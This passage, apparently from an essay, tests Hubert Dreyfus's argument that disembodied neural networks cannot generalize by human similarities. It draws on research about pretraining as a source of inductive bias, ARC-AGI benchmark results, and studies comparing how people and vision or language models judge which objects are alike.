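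In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed a whole style of picture from the training data. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or unclear cases, and used these labels to train a program that sorted the large collection. They then trained CLIP models on 57 million pictures each. The table shows the models' average accuracy on test sets from which the team had removed pictures in the wrong style.

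| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The proportion was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million, so more photographs alone would probably not restore the lost accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training on internet-sized collections creates only an illusion of generalizing to new conditions.

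The model trained on photographs still named 17.8% of the renditions correctly, from hundreds of possible categories. Some of what it learned therefore carried over, so "illusion" is too strong a word. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Still, the experiment shows that coverage explains much of CLIP's success with drawings and paintings.

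### Whether coverage answers the objection

A fall in accuracy reveals less about how a network judges similarity than a demonstrated shortcut does. The location rule predicts which pictures the star-and-moon network gets wrong, but a drop from 83% to 72% does not identify a rule. A network could judge similarity in the intended respect, but less accurately on harder pictures, just as someone reading an eye chart in dim light makes more mistakes but still goes by the shapes of the letters. The comparison with people can rule out the possibility that the new pictures are harder for everyone, but finding out what the network treats as alike would still require knowing which mistakes it makes.

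Training on more varied data offers designers a way around Dreyfus's dilemma. CLIP's designers did not have to work out that style is irrelevant to whether a picture shows a dog, because the training data contained dogs in many styles.

Training on broad data leaves open how well a network will handle inputs unlike that data. CLIP read computer-printed text well but correctly identified only 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits, fewer than a very simple classifier trained directly on the pixels of such digits. Radford and colleagues found almost no images resembling these digits in CLIP's training data. They wrote that CLIP "tries to circumvent the problem" of brittle generalization, and called it naive to assume that a large training set will cover everything.

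It is fair, however, for a network to rely on having been trained under a wide range of conditions. People can read untidy handwriting partly because they have seen a great deal of it, and Dreyfus himself thought that the brain learns what is relevant from long experience. If a network handles ordinary conditions as people do because its training covered them, it meets his practical demand that it find its way about in our world. How often it then fails depends on how often it encounters conditions its training did not cover.

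Concept shift is harder to cover with training data, since no data from before 1973 could have contained the right sales figures for 1974. Drivers had no such data either, but they noticed the queues at petrol stations without being told to look for them. The carmaker's network would have received only the three kinds of figures its designers chose. A system that also reads the news could at least receive reports of the change, though it would still have to work out how it would affect sales of large cars.

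## Pretraining as a source of inductive bias

The best reply to Dreyfus's dilemma is that a network can learn its bias, which then need not be arbitrary or built in by its designer. What people write depends on which differences matter to them, so a network that has learned to predict a great deal of human writing may start each new task already biased towards the similarities that people use.

Nobody has to label this writing by hand. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that a trivial transformation of the raw data can supply the correct outputs for supervised learning. If a program hides the last word of "She put the milk back in the fridge", the hidden word is the label. People's habit of keeping milk in the fridge determined that label, and the engineers who train the network don't have to think about where milk is kept.

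### Learning a bias from many tasks

In standard learning theory, the designer supplies a hypothesis space and the learner picks a rule from it. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, adds a level. The designer supplies a whole family of hypothesis spaces, and the learner faces a stream of related tasks from an *environment*, which is a probability distribution Q over tasks. In its simplest form, the learner works like this:

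1. It receives n tasks drawn from Q, with m examples of each.
2. For each hypothesis space in the family, it finds the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on each task, and averages these lowest error rates over the n tasks.
3. It keeps the space with the lowest average.
4. When it meets a new task, it picks a rule from that space alone.

How well a space H suits the environment is

er(H) = the average, over all tasks from Q, of the lowest error that any rule in H achieves

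Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, er(H) is, with high probability, at most slightly higher than the average the learner measured, whichever space it chose. A space that suits enough old tasks will therefore tend to suit new ones from the same environment.

Suppose the tank network had been such a learner, with a family of two spaces, one containing rules about the objects in a picture and the other rules about its brightness. It first gets fifty other tasks, such as spotting cows, lorries or bridges, with photographs taken in all weathers. Only the object space contains a good rule for every task, so the learner keeps that space. When it then gets the tank photographs, they still fit both "tank" and "sun", but the learner no longer considers "sun". Its designer did not need to know in advance that the weather would be a problem.

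A learner can acquire a measure of similarity in the same way. Baxter describes an experiment in which a program learned such a measure from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

Training on many tasks also reduces the number of examples that each one requires. Baxter showed that when networks share features across n tasks, the number of examples needed per task scales roughly as a + b/n. The term a is the number that would be enough if the right features were already known, and b reflects how many sets of features are possible. If a is 100 and b is 10,000, then, ignoring constant factors, a single task needs about 10,100 examples, but with 100 tasks each needs about 200.

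The designer still has to choose the family, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to this learner too. The guarantee also covers only new tasks from the same environment, and a bias learned from outdoor photographs might be useless for X-rays. Pretraining on text also differs somewhat from the procedure Baxter analysed, because a language model has a single task, predicting text, although that task includes many smaller ones, such as finishing a recipe or a sum. The theorem shows that a learner can acquire a suitable bias from experience, but it takes experiments to find out whether language models do.

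### When models begin to prefer grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured how a model's bias changes with the amount of pretraining. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the first class had its main verb in the "-ing" form and had "the" somewhere before "a". No sentence in the second class had either property. A model could therefore learn a rule about grammar or one about word order. The team then tested it on sentences that had only one of the two properties.

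They built 20 such tasks by pairing four grammatical properties with five surface ones, including sentence length and whether the words began with capital letters. They pretrained twelve models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

They first checked that the models could detect each property when the training examples left no doubt about the rule. Most could, even after little pretraining. But in the ambiguous tasks, the twelve models pretrained on less data mostly followed the surface rule. Only the public version showed a consistent preference for grammar, and even it followed the surface rule much of the time. The models therefore needed much more pretraining to rely on grammatical properties than to recognize them.

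The team then replaced a few of the ambiguous training examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to that rule when these made up 0.1% to 0.3% of the examples. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed 0.3% to 1%, and those pretrained on a million words never switched completely. In one task, 10 examples out of 10,000 were enough to make the public version switch.

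This is strong evidence against the view that an unrestricted network must generalize arbitrarily. More pretraining moved the models steadily in one direction and gave them a soft bias that a few examples could strengthen or override. The comparison with the public version is harder to interpret because its pretraining text also came from more kinds of source.

Whether a model should prefer grammar depends on what the user wants. The models strongly favoured capitalization over grammar, which would be wrong for a linguist but right for an editor picking out headlines. To serve both, a model must be able to change which similarity it uses.

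### Choosing a rule from sixteen examples

Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. A few examples usually fit many rules, so the rule the model follows depends mostly on its earlier training.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, tested which rule GPT-3 follows when its examples fit more than one. A typical prompt contained 16 reviews, each either a positive film review labelled 1 or a negative restaurant review labelled 0. The team then asked for the label of, say, a positive restaurant review. They tested a plain version of GPT-3 and one that OpenAI had trained further, with human feedback, to follow instructions.

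Both versions generally sorted reviews by whether they were positive rather than by topic, length or final punctuation mark. Most people would probably do the same. But the two differed on pairs of sentences, where the intended rule was, for example, whether the first sentence implied the second. The plain version tended to follow surface features such as shared words, the same shortcut that the HANS sentences exposed in BERT. The instruction-trained version followed the meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that its extra training may have included similar tasks. If so, part of its human-like bias came from deliberate teaching rather than from human writing in general.

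They also tried to steer the models towards the feature the dataset's makers had not intended, such as punctuation. With no hint, the instruction-trained version followed that feature in 30.5% of test cases, where 50% would mean no preference. An instruction describing the feature raised this to 54.7%. Adding a short explanation to each example raised it to 64.3%, more than the 51.6% they got with examples that fit only the desired rule. The instruction made the plain version follow the feature slightly less often.

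So a user could sometimes tell a model in words which kind of similarity to use. Dreyfus's account left this out because the networks he knew could not follow instructions. In these early models the effect was modest, and it was weakest where they already strongly preferred another kind.

### Giving a network a chosen bias

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give a network a particular bias without changing its architecture. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* is the probability that a learner gives to each hypothesis before any data arrive. Their prior covered formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Languages with short definitions were more probable. To transfer this preference, they repeated the following steps 25,000 times:

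1. Draw a language from the prior and make a copy of the network.
2. Train the copy on some strings from the language and test it on others.
3. Adjust the *original* network's weights so that a fresh copy would learn this language better.

They then tested the network on 56 languages they had kept out of this process. It learned them from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian program that used such a prior directly. An ordinary network with the same architecture needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program. When the team trained both networks on 8.5 million words parents had spoken to their children, the networks performed almost equally well overall. But the network with the transferred bias usually did better on repeated structures, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

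In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue that the network acquired only good starting weights, not a prior. A prior would keep constraining the network however long it trained, but when they trained it on a new language for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, its predictions for unfamiliar strings got worse. They also object that the original test considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language, many of which the network had usually seen in training.

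Their clearest example is a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. They trained the network on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As each. It then correctly predicted where strings with up to 38 As should end, but predicted the end too early for longer strings. The Bayesian program had learned the exact rule, which works for any number of As. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that this kind of training gives networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general preference for simplicity. Training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000.

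Dreyfus's argument doesn't depend much on whether the result is called a prior. The Dreyfus brothers listed a network's starting weights among the things that determine how it generalizes, and here earlier training set those weights so that the network learned new languages from far fewer examples. The failure beyond 38 As is more relevant, because the network's rule matched the intended one well past the training examples and then diverged from it. McCoy and Griffiths also chose the bias themselves, so their experiment shows that training data can give a network a bias, but not that human writing gives it the right one.

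### Dreyfus's own test

If judging which continuation of a series is reasonable depends on having a human brain and body, networks should be bad at the series puzzles that the Dreyfus brothers used as their example. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models prefer number series with short formulas, but books and websites are full of number series, so this is not a demanding test.

ARC, a set of puzzles devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, is a harder test. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to turn the largest shape red. As with 1, 2, 4, endlessly many rules fit the examples, but only the answer that the puzzle's author had in mind counts as correct. ARC therefore tests almost exactly the ability that the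 brothers said networks would lack.

The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2, consist of grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the winning system ran offline on hidden puzzles.

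ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does and even what the goal is. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. That gap closed within months. By ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. Faisal gives these later results:

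| | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in the standard setup, 81.2%.

Memory therefore explains part of the early failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues this about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found other faults in 160 games played by two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked. They also abandoned correct ideas and kept wrong ones.

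When GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median successful player among the roughly 500 members of the public ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure, since each action gives the player more evidence about the rules. So in these games, a network without a human body found what mattered from less experience than people typically needed.

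A solver can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. Suppose the intended rule is "turn the largest shape red", but the largest shape in each example is also the leftmost. A solver that turns the leftmost shape red will produce the right grid whenever the two coincide again, and will get the same score as one that learned the intended rule. A wrong rule is less likely to win a game, because the player wastes moves and has to get through several levels. GPT-6 Astra's notes are also readable, and ARC Prize found that they recorded the games' mechanics as logical rules, with the positions of objects and the order in which to move them. But ARC Prize quotes only a few of these notes, and a model's notes may leave out some of what determines its moves.

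### Whether the intelligence is borrowed

A defender of Dreyfus could say that none of this intelligence belongs to the network, because people with bodies and needs worked out what matters and the network learned it from their writing.

The bias that a network gains from pretraining does largely come from people. Dreyfus thought that human similarities come from human life, and pretraining exposes a network to writing that comes from that life. But his conclusion was that networks would not extend examples as people do, and a network can do that even if it got its bias from people. People also learn from others which things to treat alike. Most people who avoid death cap mushrooms have never been poisoned by one, and Dreyfus counted upbringing among the reasons why people generalize alike. A defender of Dreyfus would have to show that a bias learned from text lacks something that only a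 body can supply.

Results on new problems count against the more forceful version of the charge of borrowing, that a network can only repeat what people have already worked out. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Faisal mentions the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's Claude. Neither proof existed for a model to copy, though the second is weaker evidence because Alpöge contributed to it.

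These proofs are weaker evidence about everyday similarity, because mathematics has explicit standards for a correct proof. Dreyfus had already made an exception for chess, which also has explicit rules. A system that proves a famous conjecture can still misjudge which leftovers its owner would want it to throw away.

Some networks have learned to solve ARC puzzles, and so picked up much of what the puzzles' designers meant, without training on a library of human text. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small network, trained from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half, that solved 44% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard for another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights. These networks still depended on people to design the puzzles, and Vakde notes that every concept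 in the test puzzles also occurs in the training ones.

Borrowing through text is also very inefficient. Goodale and colleagues point out that children learn a language from several orders of magnitude less data than large language models require. This suggests that children start with something the models lack, and Dreyfus's candidates, the brain and the body, are reasonable. The difference in data is a good reason not to treat pretraining as a model of childhood, but it does not show that children and models end up generalizing by different similarities.

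### Coverage and rare cases

The defender could also say that a language model only seems to generalize by the similarities we use, because its training covered nearly everything people ordinarily ask about. CLIP's success with drawings depended heavily on the drawings in its training data. Millière also warns that test questions can easily leak into training data taken from the internet, which makes a model's scores misleading.

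Keeping the test puzzles hidden rules out simple leakage, but models may still have practised on similar ones, which may explain some of the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3. Baxter's model shows why this does not damage the argument. Practising many *tasks* is different from having already seen the *cases* in a new one. A player who has practised a hundred games and then wins a new one with its own rules has learned something about how to find rules. Millière describes an experiment of this kind by Lake and Baroni (2023), who trained a network on a stream of artificial tasks, each with its own made-up grammar. On new tasks, the network matched people's accuracy and made similar errors.

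The point about coverage still holds in part, because the games are a limited environment. ARC Prize itself says that they have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. They also deliberately avoid language and outside knowledge, which leaves out most of the human world in which Dreyfus expected networks to fail. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a network can discover an unfamiliar rule, but weak evidence that it will recognize what a stranger in an unfamiliar social situation would find obvious.

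The most durable reply is that agreement in common cases can hide disagreement in rare ones. Baxter's theorem leaves room for this, because it concerns an average. For any error rate γ,

share of tasks on which even the best rule in H has an error of γ or more ≤ er(H)/γ

If the average is 2%, the best available rule could still be wrong at least half the time on as many as 4% of tasks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that those tasks are unimportant. The experiments also suggest that pretraining doesn't ensure the right generalization. The version of RoBERTa with the most pretraining still often followed the surface rule, and a hundred copies of BERT with identical pretraining diverged on sentences that their fine-tuning had left ambiguous.

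No finite test can exclude such cases. But someone who relies only on them has given up Dreyfus's forecast that a disembodied network would fail to find its way about in our world, and is making the narrower claim that it will sometimes fail in cases that are hard to predict. People also disagree about unusual cases, which is one reason courts have to decide questions such as whether a rule about vehicles covers a skateboard. The worrying cases are those where people would all agree but the network gives a different answer.

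## Comparing human and machine judgements of similarity

In 2002 Dreyfus wrote that the odds were overwhelmingly against a disembodied network responding to the same similarities that people see. Researchers can test this by giving people and networks the same objects, recording which ones each treats as most alike, and counting how often the answers match.

### Ratings, odd ones out and matrices

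Lampinen and Greff (2025) report in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that most people shown photographs of a fox, a cat and a starfish pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision networks pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

Researchers can measure human judgements of similarity by having people rate each pair, say from 1 for very different to 7 for very alike, but one person's 6 may be another person's 4. The odd-one-out method avoids this problem because people only choose which of three items, such as a fox, a cat and a starfish, is least like the other two. Someone who picks the starfish has in effect judged the fox and the cat to be the closest pair. *Aligned Machine* (2026), a test for models that handle both pictures and text, uses the similar method of choosing which of two pairs is more alike.

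For a network, researchers can calculate the answer from its representations. Each picture produces a list of numbers inside the network, and the usual measure of similarity between two lists x and y is the cosine:

similarity = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (length of x × length of y)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose a tiny network represents each picture with two numbers, the first for four-legged shapes and the second for sandy colours. The fox is (1, 2), the cat (1, 0) and the starfish (0, 2). The table compares the network's similarities with one person's made-up ratings. In the last column, each picture's second number counts a quarter as much.

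| Pair | Person's rating | Network | Network, colour reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and cat | 6 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Fox and starfish | 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Cat and starfish | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network's closest pair is the fox and the starfish, so its odd one out is the cat. When colour is reduced, the odd one out is the starfish.

A third method compares all the similarities at once. A similarity matrix has a row and a column for every object, and each cell holds the similarity of one pair. Three objects give three different pairs, as in the table. Researchers then correlate the person's matrix with the network's, often using only the order of the pairs. Here the original network swaps the person's first and second pairs, and the standard formula for rank correlation gives

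1 − 6 × (1² + 1² + 0²) / (3 × (3² − 1)) = 0.5

where 1 would be perfect agreement. The same network scores zero on the odd-one-out question, so a score means little without the method that produced it. To get a matrix from people, researchers often have them drag pictures around a screen until similar ones are close together.

### How far people agree with one another

Much of this research uses THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. The objects form about 1.06 billion possible groups of three, so researchers collect choices for only a small sample.

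People almost always agree on the odd one out among a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but they divide over a knife, a table and a candelabra. Suppose half of them pick the knife, 30% the table and 20% the candelabra. A system that always gives the same answer can then match at most half of their choices, a limit called the noise ceiling. For THINGS, the psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 groups of three and estimated that the best possible predictor would match about 67.2% of individual choices.

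Guessing matches 33.3% of human judgements, so a network that matches 60% has covered nearly four fifths of the distance between guessing and the ceiling, even though 60% sounds low.

### What raises agreement

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared a wide range of vision networks with the THINGS choices. Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet pictures matched the human choices hardly any better (the correlation was 0.10), and larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Different architectures had similar scores when they were trained with the same objective (the quantity that training tries to improve), but copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives had quite different scores.

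The Dreyfus brothers suggested that a network might need the brain's architecture to generalize as people do. In this comparison, architecture made almost no difference, though none of the networks was much like a brain.

The team then reweighted the networks' representations, as in the last column of the table, using a linear transformation, which can also mix the numbers together. They fitted the transformation to people's choices about some of the objects. Agreement with people rose substantially on the remaining objects and on two other collections, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen. So the networks already had much of the information people were using, but gave it the wrong weight.

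After reweighting, networks trained on captioned pictures or on a very large set of labelled ones matched 60% to 61.5% of human choices. A statistical model that Muttenthaler and colleagues built from people's answers about the same objects reached 64%. The networks did well on animals and food but worse on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. The team doubted that more pictures alone would close the gap, because training sets of 400 million and 6.6 billion pictures led to similar scores.

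### Retraining networks on human judgements

A later project changed the networks themselves. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a paper that *Nature* published in 2025, retrained several vision networks to judge similarity more as people do. Training them directly on THINGS doesn't work, as Lampinen and Greff explain, because it has too few pictures. The networks overfit and lose many of their earlier skills. The team's method was to make a much larger set of simulated judgements:

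1. They reweighted the representations of one strong network to match the THINGS choices, including how divided people were. This network became the teacher.
2. They used the teacher's similarities to sort ImageNet pictures into broad groups.
3. They drew sets of three pictures, two from one group and one from another, and recorded the teacher's similarities for each set.
4. They trained other networks to reproduce these similarities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

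To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people. On questions that involved broadly different kinds of thing, the original networks gave the most common human answer between 36% and 57% of the time, so the worst was barely better than guessing. The retrained networks gave it 66% to 69% of the time, while a single person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time.

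A network can score higher than people do on agreement with human judgements. If four out of five people give the same answer, a network that also gives it scores 100%, while the five people average 80% because one of them disagrees. The retrained networks were closer to the typical answer than most individuals are, which is easier than reproducing how people differ.

The gains were smaller for fine distinctions within one category. Scores had ranged from 46% to 63% and now ranged from 59% to 63%, still below the human figure of 66%. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also found that vision models generally agree less with people on broad similarities than on fine ones, so there was more room for improvement on broad similarities.

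In one of the original networks, pictures of lizards lay close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After retraining, the lizards lay closer to other animals. The retrained networks' uncertainty also correlated with how long people took to answer, at about 0.5 on the broad questions, where the original networks had shown almost no correlation. Ma and Peters had recommended comparing response times because two systems can give the same answer but differ in how difficult it was to reach.

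Retraining also improved performance on other tasks. The team tested four networks on ten collections of pictures, giving them one labelled example of each class, and retraining raised accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. One network became 2.7 times as accurate on pet photographs. The retrained networks also did better on four tests that drew the training and test examples of each class from different subgroups, as with different breeds of dog.

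These results support part of Dreyfus's argument. He thought that a network needs our similarities to generalize well in our world, and networks whose similarities were closer to ours did generalize better. The results count against another part, because the networks acquired those similarities from a few million choices about photographs, with no change to their architecture and without their designers having to list which respects matter.

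The team also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose Google models that newer ones have since replaced. They roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better original vision networks, but did worse than the retrained ones.

### The same choice for different reasons

As with shortcuts, the same answer can have different reasons. Given a fox, a cat and a plate, someone might pick the plate as the odd one out because it is not an animal, or because it is not furry.

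Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, investigated which properties people and a vision network use to judge similarity. From 4.7 million human choices, they derived a short list of dimensions, such as "animal" or "round". A program gave every object a weight on each dimension and adjusted the weights until the objects' similarities predicted people's choices. Most weights were zero, and none could be negative. They did the same for 20 million choices calculated from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. People's choices required 68 dimensions and the network's required 70.

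The two similarity matrices had a correlation of 0.55. Most of the human dimensions were about what things are or what they are for, while more of the network's dimensions were about how things look, or mixed the two. Even dimensions that seemed to match turned out to differ. The network's "animal" dimension gave high weights to some cages and pieces of mesh, and very low weights to some animals. In a sizable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice using different dimensions. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did, though CLIP did so less than VGG-16.

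Language models can err in the opposite direction. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put the THINGS questions to GPT-3.5, using short descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using the pictures. They collected 4.7 million choices from each model and summarized them with 66 dimensions. Both models had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and technology, as people do. They also had finer categories that people's choices did not require, such as headwear and frozen treats, but neither had separate dimensions for red or black.

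This is unsurprising for GPT-3.5, since dictionary-style descriptions often leave out an object's colour. It is more telling for Gemini, which could have used the colours in the pictures. People's choices also drew on more dimensions at once. Explaining nearly all of the predictable part of the choices took 7 to 13 dimensions per object for people, 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

Du and colleagues count 38 of the 66 dimensions as shared by people and both models, but they required a correlation of only 0.2. At a stricter threshold of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one. Both models are several generations old, so the missing colours may be weak evidence about current models. The large overlap is stronger evidence, because it would disappear only if later models had become less like people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations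 from language prediction* (2025) also found that representations learned only by predicting text could predict people's judgements about concepts.

How closely a model's similarity judgements match human ones also depends on how researchers measure them. When Du and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL, a small model, to choose the odd one out, the resulting similarity matrix correlated at 0.70 with the human one. The correlation was only 0.42 when they calculated similarities from the model's internal representations of the pictures. Studies that examine only internal representations may therefore underestimate how well a model can use human similarities when asked to.

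### Mistakes in common

Another test asks whether people and networks misclassify the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, called this *error consistency*. Two observers who are usually right will agree on most pictures by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

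"Agreement" here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If they are right with probabilities p and q, the agreement expected by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). For two observers who are each right 80% of the time, that is 0.68. If they agree on 84% of the pictures, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

On the hybrids from the texture-or-shape test, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person. Networks were much more consistent with one another. CORnet-S has feedback connections modelled on the brain's visual system, but these did not make its mistakes more human. Its κ was 0.71 with ResNet-50 and only 0.07 with people.

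A difference in accuracy can account for part of such a gap. Suppose a person classifies about 75% of the pictures correctly and a network about 95%. Even if the person misclassifies every picture the network does, the two are both right or both wrong on only 80% of the pictures. Chance alone would give 72.5%, so κ cannot exceed 0.27. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a network's κ with people must approach zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low scores from 2020.

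Small samples are another problem. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated earlier results and confirmed that people agree more with one another than with networks, but the margins of error were too wide to rank individual networks. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for agreement between people and networks trained on web-scale data. Each picture was shown to only one person, so these values can't be compared with agreement between people.

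In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 newer models on black silhouettes of objects. In the 2020 study, people had recognized 75% of such silhouettes and networks an average of 54%. By 2026, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, all commercial models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also matched people's mistakes about as well as people match one another's. The other 30 matched them less well, with a median of 78% of the level of agreement between people. Higher accuracy cannot fully explain this difference, because several of the 30 were about as accurate as the leading four.

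The test used only 80 silhouettes, so the exact scores are uncertain. Models that did well on one kind of similarity often did not do well on another, so a single score for how human a model is would hide these differences. For example, DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled pictures, was the best of the purely visual networks at picking the odd colour out, but only average at picking the odd object out.

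### A gap in degree, for common objects

Reweighting brought the networks most of the way to the noise ceiling, even on objects that the researchers had not used to fit the weights. It could not have done so if the networks lacked the respects of similarity that people use. On photographs of common objects, the gap between networks and people is therefore mainly one of degree. The networks represent many of the respects that people use, but give some too much weight and others too little.

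A difference in weight can still change the answer, as it does for the fox, the cat and the starfish. People also change the weights as the context changes. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities picks the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. When a picture of a deer provides the context, people pick the canoe, because the cart includes a horse.

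The team built a model that calculates a separate similarity for each context c:

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A꜀ xⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the representations of two pictures, and A꜀ is a table of weights that a small trained network computes from the context picture. With the deer as context, the model gives more weight to animals and less to vehicles. Letting the weights vary with the context improved its predictions of human choices by up to 15%. This is a direct but limited answer to Dreyfus's worry that a network would be stuck with similarities suited to one context.

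The comparison is limited by how Born and colleagues obtained the human choices. In the original experiment, people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. The team then counted each unchosen picture as an odd one out. The model has therefore learned to answer something close to "which of these is least like a deer?" In everyday life, the context for judging similarity is often a purpose that no picture shows, such as packing for a journey or clearing up after a party.

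The human judgements in these studies also come from a narrower group than people in general. The THINGS choices were made by online workers who, according to Du and colleagues, were mostly English speakers comfortable with technology. Du and colleagues argue that such judgements vary little between demographic groups. But Muttenthaler and colleagues, who used the same collection for retraining, warn that similarity judgements may differ between individuals and cultures. They add that human judgement has flaws that a technical system may do better without.

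Nearly all of this evidence concerns things that people can easily name. Agreement was lower on the artificial pictures that Reznik and colleagues generated to make networks disagree, and model metamers show that a network can treat two pictures as the same when no person would. The retrained networks did improve, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people find easier. Some of what they learned from human judgements therefore extends to difficult photographs, but photographs of familiar things cannot show whether it also extends to objects and situations that are new to people as well.

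## Whether human similarity depends on a human body

The networks that came closest to human judgements of similarity had no bodies, though people with bodies had taken the photographs and made the choices that trained them. In 2002 Dreyfus named three ways in which having the same kind of body leads people to generalize alike:

1. *Brain structure.* The brain fixes some responses before any learning. A plate seen at an angle, for example, still looks round, although its image in the eye is an ellipse.
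2. *The order and frequency of experience.* People notice things within reach early and often, so the ways of reaching and gripping them become similarities that everyone shares.
3. *Satisfaction.* People learn to treat situations as alike when the same kind of response satisfies them.

Dreyfus wrote that these "may be all that is needed" to explain human agreement. If one of them is also necessary, a learner that lacks it should group things differently from people, however good its training is.

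### Learning objects from a child's view

The innate standard of similarity that Quine described could be very general or include specific knowledge. Some psychologists think that infants have innate expectations about objects, space and categories. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, tested how much a network could learn without such expectations. They trained general-purpose networks on about 200 hours of unlabeled video from a head-mounted camera that a child wore for an hour or two most weeks, from age 6 to 30 months.

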